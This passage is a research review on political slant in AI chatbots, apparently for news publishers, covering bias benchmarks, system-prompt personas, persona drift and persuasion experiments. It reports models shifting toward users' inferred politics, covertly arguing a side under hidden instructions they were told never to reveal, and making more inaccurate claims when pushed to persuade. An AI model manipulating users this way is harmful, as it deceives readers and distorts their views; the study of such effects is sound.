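Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs, so an even-handedness score of 95 percent means roughly 68 failures like this one. The score also depends somewhat on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the requested task.

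OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different approach, using about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used. A grader scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, states political opinions as the model's own, covers one side more than the other, or refuses without good reason.

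The Washington Post ran a simpler test (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It asked each model more than two dozen policy questions from Dartmouth and Stanford researchers, limited the answers to 30 words and recorded whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Argue each side when asked | Even-handed: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
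| OpenAI, October 2025 | Stay objective when the question is slanted | Bias: o3 0.138, GPT-4o 0.107; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier models |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer a policy question in 30 words | OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers; Gemini gave both sides in over 90% |

Newer Claude models score about the same on Anthropic's test. The company reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6 in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

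These results look contradictory, especially for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model in the Post's test as GPT-5.5, which was released after the models OpenAI had scored as close to objective. OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't reproduce the findings. The 30-word limit probably explains part of the gap, since a model with so little room may drop the second side, but Gemini fit both sides within the same limit.

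The tests also measure different things. Anthropic checks whether a model will argue for whichever side someone requests, while the Post checks which side it argues for when no one requests one. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. The first matters more to a publisher that plans to give explicit instructions, and the second to one that plans to say nothing about politics and hope for balance.

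### Why a quiz and a conversation disagree

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to questionnaires with their votes on 48 real Swiss referenda. According to Timoneda, most of the models were left-leaning on the questionnaires and moderate on the referenda. A questionnaire item tends to state a general principle, and the model rates how strongly it agrees. A referendum concerns a specific law with costs attached, which is closer to what a newspaper's readers ask about.

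A forced choice also removes most of the options a model has in conversation, such as laying out both sides, hedging or declining. The model may also adjust its answers to whoever it infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that bias tests partly measure this adjustment. When six models were told that the person asking was a conservative Republican, all of them moved right, and by much more than they moved left for a progressive. If a model normally infers that someone giving it a political quiz is on the left, some of its left-leaning score comes from agreeing with that person. Training on human ratings encourages this habit, known as sycophancy, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

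### When the system prompt takes a side

Timoneda cites *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a persona in the system prompt determines a model's answers more than the choice of model does. The researchers wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, each phrased to the model as "You believe...". The personas leaned economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in three strengths. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered a 70-item political quiz ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

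The persona accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in the economic scores and 93 percent of the variation in the social ones. The choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent of either. The models also became more decisive. They picked the neutral option for 38 percent of questions without a persona and 2 percent with the most radical economic-left persona.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are high partly because they chose personas that were far apart. When Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, the model explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The small share of variation explained by the model in Bućan's experiment is more informative, because it would have been much larger if one of the seven models had refused to play a conservative.

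Whether models take on left and right personas equally well depends on whether one measures how far they move or how close they get to the target. The strongest economic-right persona moved the models by an average of 52 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with 38 points for its left-wing counterpart. But the models ended up closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points), because nearly all had started on the left. A right-leaning newspaper may therefore see a bigger change from the default but still get a model slightly further from the viewpoint it requested.

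A model's starting position may not explain all such differences. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas such as whom to treat first in an emergency. In about 40 percent of the cases where a model had no initial preference, it was easier to push in one direction than the other.

Models have more trouble adopting unusual combinations of political views than a standard left or right position. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked for mixtures such as economically right and socially progressive. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the requested views when the combination was familiar (left with progressive, or right with traditional) than when it was mixed. When a persona described only economics and the role of government, the model's answers about tradition shifted too. The quiz itself may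 link these views to some extent. Even so, a newspaper that favours free markets and liberal social policy should check that its chatbot doesn't give conservative answers about the family.

A more detailed prompt can help a model follow its assigned political line. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that richer persona descriptions let larger models reach further towards the economic extremes, while models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did not benefit. It also found that, on social questions, models given a left-wing authoritarian persona followed the left-wing part much more reliably than the authoritarian part.

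*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models with paired prompts in several languages. The models hedged more when arguing the "con" side and refused to argue it 2.86 times as often as the "pro" side, though three models produced most of the refusals. The con side was sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. If the same holds for system prompts, a newspaper that opposes a bill would get more hedging and refusals than one that supports it. Changing the language shifted the models' neutral point more than changing the model did, so a publisher with editions in two languages can't assume that a test in one covers both.

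### When the reader pushes back

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models in conditions closer to those of a publisher's chatbot, which writes paragraphs for readers who have their own opinions. They had models write comments of up to 200 words on short news items and scored the political stance of each comment. Five of the models were tested with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt, and with readers who did or didn't reveal their own politics.

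The persona explained between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in stance, far below the figures from the quiz. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Bućan and colleagues scored whole questionnaires, which averages out differences between questions, while Fu and colleagues scored each comment separately, and most of their variation came from the individual items. Still, a persona seems likely to control free text less tightly than it controls multiple-choice answers.

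The persona also did almost nothing to limit the reader's influence. It changed the model's starting position, but explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a reader's identity or opinion then moved the model. If a reader of the right-leaning paper began by saying she can't live on the minimum wage, the chatbot would probably start from the paper's position and then move some way towards hers. It might also leave out one side's facts. In tests without a persona, a stated opinion raised the share of answers that did this from 9 to 28 percent.

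This accommodation can affect which sources a model cites as well as its wording. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested AI agents that cite sources, including some agents with a stored note that the user was a Republican. With the note, the first three citations shifted to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Of the six models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a clear effect individually. A publisher that restricts its chatbot to its own archive would avoid most of this shift.

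A model's persona can fade over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default behaviour, and did so faster when users wanted practical help than when they asked the character about itself. Li and colleagues (2024), as described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), saw significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows.

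None of these studies tested how long a political persona lasts, and an editorial line may not drift the way a fictional character such as a vampire does. If a newspaper's chatbot does drift, a reader who asks it three questions will probably never notice, but one who argues with it for half an hour might end up getting answers close to the AI developer's default.

### Does an instructed slant make a model less accurate?

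There is little evidence on this question. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes an experiment with a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot judged true headlines correctly 88 to 91 percent of the time, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. The gap was smaller on false headlines, which the left-leaning bot judged correctly 90 to 91 percent of the time and the right-leaning one 85 to 91 percent.

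Each bot could search only certain websites, and its accuracy depended partly on those sites, so this result doesn't show that a conservative persona makes a bot less accurate. A right-leaning bot with better sources might have done as well as the left-leaning one. Isolating the effect of the instruction would require giving the bots the same sites and changing only the political line.

### Five ways to treat a reader

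Timoneda uses the term "speech regime" for a model's policy on whom it answers and what it tells them. He argues that this policy matters more than the model's average political score, which hides it. To measure it, he ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each one, a user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza.

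| Regime | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engager | Answers most people and moves towards their view | GPT-5.5 on abortion |
| Abstainer | Takes no position with almost anyone | Gemma 4 on abortion |
| Selective abstainer | Takes a position with some kinds of user and not others | Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion |
| Conditional engager | Rarely takes a position, but moves towards the user when it does | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Small 3.2 on abortion |
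| Fixed position | Gives nearly everyone the same answer | Most systems on climate change |

On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of those to everyone else. DeepSeek took a position in about a quarter of its answers, but those answers ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 depending on the user.

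All six systems adapted to the user's taste in pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, since they can accommodate people on trivial matters. All six also condemned Nazism to every user. On climate change, Grok was the main exception. In roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics, it sided with them outright and called the warming mostly natural.

The regimes don't carry over neatly from one issue to another. On Catalan independence, Claude abstained with everyone and DeepSeek became an engager.

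Timoneda counts an answer that sets out both sides without choosing as a refusal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules make such answers the default on contested questions. A model classed as an "abstainer" may therefore be behaving as its developer intended. This doesn't explain Claude's different treatment of conservatives, although that finding is based on only 65 answers in which Claude took a position.

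### When the model changes and the prompt doesn't

Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 in July with conversations he had saved from Grok 3 in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, averaging 0.8 with strongly conservative users, but its answers to strongly liberal users scored between 3.9 and 4.7. It also took a position more often with conservative users than Grok 3 had.

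The two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 when refusals were counted as the midpoint. A publisher tracking only the average would have seen almost no change. The conversations can't show whether xAI intended it.

How an update affects a publisher depends on how specific its prompt is. A newspaper that has told the model to oppose the minimum wage bill will probably still get opposition after an update. But a newspaper that has told it only to answer readers' questions from the archive has left the treatment of liberal and conservative readers to the AI developer, and an update can change that treatment overnight. Staying on a fixed version of the model postpones the problem until the developer withdraws that version. Grok 3 is already unavailable, so nobody can repeat the February test.

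The newspaper would catch some of this by rerunning a fixed set of test questions after every change, as La Silla Vacía does. To catch a shift like Grok's, it would also have to ask each question while posing as different kinds of reader, and record which of them got an answer.

### Products that the tests leave out

Most published scores describe an assistant that no publisher has customized. The six systems Timoneda tested had no editorial instructions. Anthropic states in a footnote that businesses using its model directly may configure Claude to reflect their own values, so its 95 percent score doesn't apply to a newspaper's product. OpenAI left web search out of its test, so its score doesn't reflect any slant from the choice of sources.

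One product the Post tested has a declared political line. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its model, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. This may not contradict Bućan and colleagues, who easily turned seven models conservative, because the Post sent every model its own short system prompt about length and style. If Gab normally supplies Arya's politics through a system prompt, the test may have removed them. If Gab trained them into the model, the training didn't work very well. Schaul doesn't say which method Gab used, and Gab didn't respond to a request for comment.

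Bućan and colleagues did customize models the way an operator would, but only with quiz answers. Fu and colleagues did so with free text, but their personas were types of American voter, and each conversation lasted a single turn. None of these studies gave a model a newspaper's instructions and archive and then let readers argue with it.

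## How far can a slanted chatbot move its readers' opinions?

A chatbot that openly argues with someone about politics can shift that person's opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes. When researchers had a chatbot slip its arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, opinions barely moved. A newspaper's chatbot doesn't closely resemble either case. Its readers come to ask about the news, but mostly not for an argument, and many probably agree with the paper already.

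### One conversation with a persuader

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

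In the average version of the experiment, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points. A 9.4-point shift could come from nearly everyone moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 9.4 percent of people changed sides. When the researchers went back to some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

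Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, which is closer to what a newspaper's chatbot does when it gives one short answer. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more than reading its message did. This implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points, which is most of the effect of a conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more, with a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that training. The researchers also had a second model score at least a dozen possible replies and pick the one most likely to persuade, which raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A publisher that runs a downloaded model could do something similar.

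Most publishers can change only the model's instructions, and the researchers compared eight strategies for writing them. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two campaigning techniques, moral reframing (casting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on exchanging personal experiences), did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

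Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict political messages that exploit what a chatbot knows about an individual, so they may be restricting one of the weaker methods of persuasion. The strongest method in this study, giving many facts for one side, is also common on newspaper editorial pages. However, the researchers tailored arguments to people's attitudes and demographics, and didn't test whether a chatbot could persuade someone by exploiting their particular fears.

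### More persuasive, less accurate

The researchers used another model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but accuracy fell when chatbots were instructed to fill their answers with facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78 to 62 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining every setting that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made between five and six, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive chatbot and about one for the average chatbot.

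The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author on the study, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. If so, a chatbot limited to one newspaper's archive could run out sooner. Before telling it to argue, the publisher would want to know whether it would then stop making claims, which would make it less persuasive, or start inventing them.

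Rand also worked on a study of elections, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. They had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Waldron reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of campaign ads in 2016 and 2020.

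Waldron says that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points, but Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gives a figure of 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Both figures are much smaller than the shifts of about 10 points among opposing voters in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118).

Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump, which probably explains part of the difference. A further experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations about a state ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved people by 10 points or more. A newspaper's chatbot might therefore have more influence on an obscure ballot measure than on a presidential race.

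When the researchers stopped these chatbots from citing facts, the effect also fell, by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai think persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Whatever the cause, a right-leaning newspaper has more reason to check its chatbot's facts.

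### A slanted answer to an ordinary question

Readers can also encounter a slant without having a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock pages of search results on publicly debated health topics to 2,004 people. Each page had an AI-written summary that stressed the benefits, one that stressed the harms, or no summary. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

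People's attitudes moved towards whichever summary they saw, by 0.25 standard deviations (SD) if it covered benefits and 0.27 if it covered harms. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's opinions are. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 SD moves someone from the middle to further in that direction than about 60 percent of people, while a shift of 0.03 SD moves them further than about 51 percent.

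The effect on support for related policies was less consistent. Summaries of harms moved support by 0.23 SD, while summaries of benefits moved it by 0.04 SD, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle. Summaries of benefits were more persuasive to people who knew little about the topic and to people who trusted AI.

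This format, a short text with links, is close to what a newspaper's chatbot produces. Its slant also came from emphasis, as in the first pair of answers in the minimum wage example. But the researchers made the pages and chose the questions, and people may hold their views on taxes or immigration more firmly than those on a health debate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose their own topics. They built a general assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota small amounts to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

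For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two opposing the person's existing view of it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fit naturally.

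The other two groups used the assistant without the instruction. One of them, with 632 people, also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have a settled opinion on it, politicians from across the spectrum have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday subjects. They picked the two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, partly because both readily used openings in a conversation to bring up the assigned view. In simulated exchanges, DeepSeek argued the assigned side in 45 out of 60 cases and Claude in 53 out of 60.

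Eight weeks with the covert version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.069 SD. One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. On whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, the covert version moved support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the open conversation by an estimated 21.

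The effect was small partly because the covert group rarely encountered basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. The share rose to 60 percent over the remaining three weeks. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

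The models were also better at slipping in support for basic income than opposition to it. In the first week, 29 percent of people whose assistant favoured the policy came across the subject, compared with 16 percent of those whose assistant opposed it. The opposing assistants often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while the supporting ones tended to skip its drawbacks. *Clash of Languages* found a similar reluctance in models assigned the "con" side of a question.

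The covert effect was more than twice as large among people the assistant pushed towards basic income as among those it pushed away from it. The difference probably reflects how the assistant delivered its persuasion rather than supporters of basic income being harder to persuade, because supporters moved more than opponents in the open conversation.

### What the average hides

The figure of 0.034 SD covers everyone in the covert group, including the 40 percent who never came across basic income. Suppose those people didn't move at all. The whole effect then came from the other 60 percent, and their average shift was:

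0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues do a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side rather than just mentioning the subject. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met this definition by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136. So the people who received the argument still moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

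Both calculations assume that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through the conversations they count, which might not be true. The instruction described the model as a supporter or opponent of basic income who should gently guide the conversation, so it could have slanted answers about welfare or automation even when the model never named the policy. If those answers changed the opinions of some of the other 40 percent, the exposed people's opinions shifted by less than 0.057 SD.

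Dividing by the exposure rate also doesn't show how the argument would have affected people whose conversations never gave the assistant a chance to make it. They might be less interested in economics and easier to sway, or they might ignore the argument. And the calculation treats someone who saw one sentence in August the same as someone who saw five arguments in September.

The comparison with the open conversation is somewhat unfair because the researchers measured that conversation's effect straight afterwards, while the covert group's last mention of basic income could have been weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure. That is about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people used the assistant differently from the rest, so their result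 is only suggestive.

The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too. Velez and colleagues had planned to check after four more weeks, but cancelled that survey because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg's study, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.13 to 0.15 within a month. That would be roughly four times the covert effect for the whole group, and about twice the 0.068 SD for people who received the argument. The gap would be much smaller than the tenfold difference between the headline figures.

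Part of the remaining difference may come from how little the assistant said. Its sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer more openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those expected to offer the fewest, but their opinions didn't move any further. However, the two groups differed by only about one persuasive conversation in eight weeks, which is a weak test of whether repetition works.

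### When the researchers chose the topic

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter experiment, arguably more relevant to newspapers, on the same platform. They randomly gave each participant's assistant one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One was to give a balanced account. The other was to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid volunteering the harms, search for supportive sources, and never reveal any of this. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant.

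The slanted instruction moved people's opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight weeks on basic income. The slant was just as hidden as in the main experiment. The main difference was that people were discussing the topic itself, so the model could make its case at length without waiting for an opening.

Three weeks later, the shift had shrunk to 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. The slant mostly changed people's beliefs about harm, making them less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people or that scientists consider it harmful. Agreement with the statement about scientists was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first survey. Opinions on whether to ban social media for children under 16 hardly changed at any point.

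In the minimum wage example, an editor who cuts the chatbot's statement that economists disagree could change a reader's idea of what experts think, even if the reader's view of the bill stays the same.

The researchers registered the main experiment in advance, but not this one. They also compared the slanted assistant with a balanced one here, whereas the other figures come from comparisons with no persuasion, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with them.

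### Would a newspaper's readers be easier to move?

The main experiment suggests that a general assistant with a hidden political slant has little influence, because politics seldom comes up. Other data also show that political conversations are uncommon. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu 2026) classified 4.30 million publicly available chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. Most of that content was practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

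But the argument's rarity can't fully explain the small effect, since people who did receive it also changed their opinions little. The size of the effect also seems to depend on whether the conversation is about the topic or only mentions it in passing.

| Study | What people encountered | Who chose the topic | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, final survey | An open argument about basic income | The researchers | 0.36 SD |
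| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided summary of a health debate | The researchers | 0.25 to 0.27 SD |
| Velez and colleagues, shorter experiment | A hidden slant in a conversation about social media | The researchers | 0.17 SD |
| Velez and colleagues, main experiment | Hidden asides about basic income over eight weeks | The participants | 0.034 SD |

Readers of a news chatbot choose what to ask, as in the main experiment, but they come for the news, so many of their questions should already be political. When a reader asks about the minimum wage, the chatbot can slant the whole answer without first having to steer the conversation there from holiday plans. The search summaries and the social media experiment are the closest matches to this situation, so a shift of around 0.2 SD seems plausible for someone who gets a slanted answer on an unfamiliar issue. The shift would probably fade within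 weeks unless the reader kept coming back, and none of these studies tested repeated conversations on the same political topic.

A publisher can also get readers to ask political questions more often. Velez and colleagues took five weeks to reach a third of the covert group, then reached nearly as many more people in three weeks, mostly by changing what people saw on the home page. USA Today's DeeperDive already offers ready-made questions, and most of its users ask only those.

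The effect may also be smaller than 0.2 SD. People who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will keep up a long, demanding political discussion without being paid. Survey-takers may also be unusually easy to persuade. When Velez and colleagues tried open arguments about basic income on an online survey panel, DeepSeek moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD in the main sample.

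The risk that users will notice a slant could limit a general assistant more than a newspaper. People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI company that loses users this way has a reason to stop slanting its assistant. A newspaper with a known political outlook may lose fewer readers, because they expect the slant.

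### Readers who already agree

People tend to pick a chatbot that shares their politics, which limits how many minds a slanted one can change. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* describes an experiment in which 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking bots after seeing examples of the outlets each would use. These included The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot, and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 89 percent of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64 percent of conservatives.

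Readers who already agree have less room to move. In Hackenburg's study, people who disagreed at the start moved an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants, so the rest must have averaged less than 9.4. In the election experiments, chatbots only slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate the chatbot was promoting.

But people who generally agree with a newspaper can still disagree with it on some issues. A subscriber to the right-leaning paper might share its views on crime and immigration but want a higher minimum wage, and the chatbot could persuade her on that issue. A partisan chatbot's main effect might then be to make its readers agree more with their own side, rather than to convert people from the other side. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

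More than a third of conservatives and three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so a left-leaning newspaper's chatbot could have quite a mixed audience.

Once people were using a bot, its politics made little difference to whether they believed it. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when either bot correctly called it true, and fell by about as much when a bot wrongly called it false. People gave somewhat less weight to a bot they saw as politically distant when it confirmed a true headline that didn't suit their own side, but otherwise they mostly accepted the bot's verdict. These results concern trust in particular headlines, not opinions on policy. Still, a reader who disagrees with a newspaper's politics may well accept its chatbot's account of the facts, including its mistakes.

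No known experiment has tested a chatbot under a real newspaper's name. The name could matter a good deal, because someone who has trusted a paper for twenty years may accept more from its chatbot than from an unfamiliar one in a survey. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted the platform (0.060 SD) than among those who didn't (0.021 SD), but the difference could be due to chance.

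A newspaper's chatbot also reaches far fewer people than a general assistant. If the 1-point estimate for covert persuasion is right, a general assistant with 10 million users would change the minds of 100,000 people. A newspaper's chatbot with 100,000 users would have to change every user's mind to match that.

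## Does telling readers about the slant protect them?

In experiments, telling people which side a chatbot favours, or showing them its instructions to persuade, has cut its influence by a quarter to a half. Telling them only that it is an AI, or that AI can be biased, had no measurable effect.

Some people think an AI developer has no reason to interfere with a chatbot's editorial line if the line is disclosed. They argue that readers of a party newspaper know its politics and discount what they read. A newspaper that declares its chatbot's politics, on this view, gives readers the same chance and respects them as adults who can weigh an argument.

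The argument assumes that readers notice the declaration and that noticing it weakens the slant's effect. Neither assumption is certain, even for older media. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to switch to voting Republican. Those viewers may not yet have known the new channel's politics, however.

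Readers who have learned to discount a newspaper's opinion pages might not do the same with its chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research finding that people resist chatbots less than human sources because they see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading.

### About half of people spotted the bias

Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Republicans and Democrats discuss politics with a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After consulting the conservative model, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans' services 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

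When the researchers asked afterwards, 54 percent of those who had used a slanted model said it was probably or definitely biased. The model seemed to have influenced them as much as it influenced the other users.

This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. Only about 100 people noticed, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign who noticed. If the people who noticed had the chatbots that pushed hardest, that would hide any protection they got from noticing.

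Knowing about AI may have protected readers a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less towards the conservative model's view on topics that conservatives tend to support. The evidence for other groups and tasks was weaker or absent. Fisher and colleagues suggest teaching people about AI, but people who already know a lot about it may differ from others in ways that a course wouldn't reproduce.

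### Warnings about writing assistants failed

Some of the most discouraging results come from studies of AI tools that suggest the next few words as people type. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues started this line of work with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which they asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in opinion probably wouldn't last.

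*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardized testing moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It also shifted the opinions of the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading a list of the same arguments had less effect.

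In the second experiment, people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them about the assistant's bias before they started and others right after they finished. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who weren't told. Most people who used the biased assistants called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the suggestions had affected their thinking.

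These results may not apply directly to a newspaper's chatbot, which usually answers questions. Williams-Ceci suspects that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, but someone reading a chatbot's answer didn't write it. The results would apply more closely if a reader asked the chatbot to help write a letter to a state senator about the minimum wage bill.

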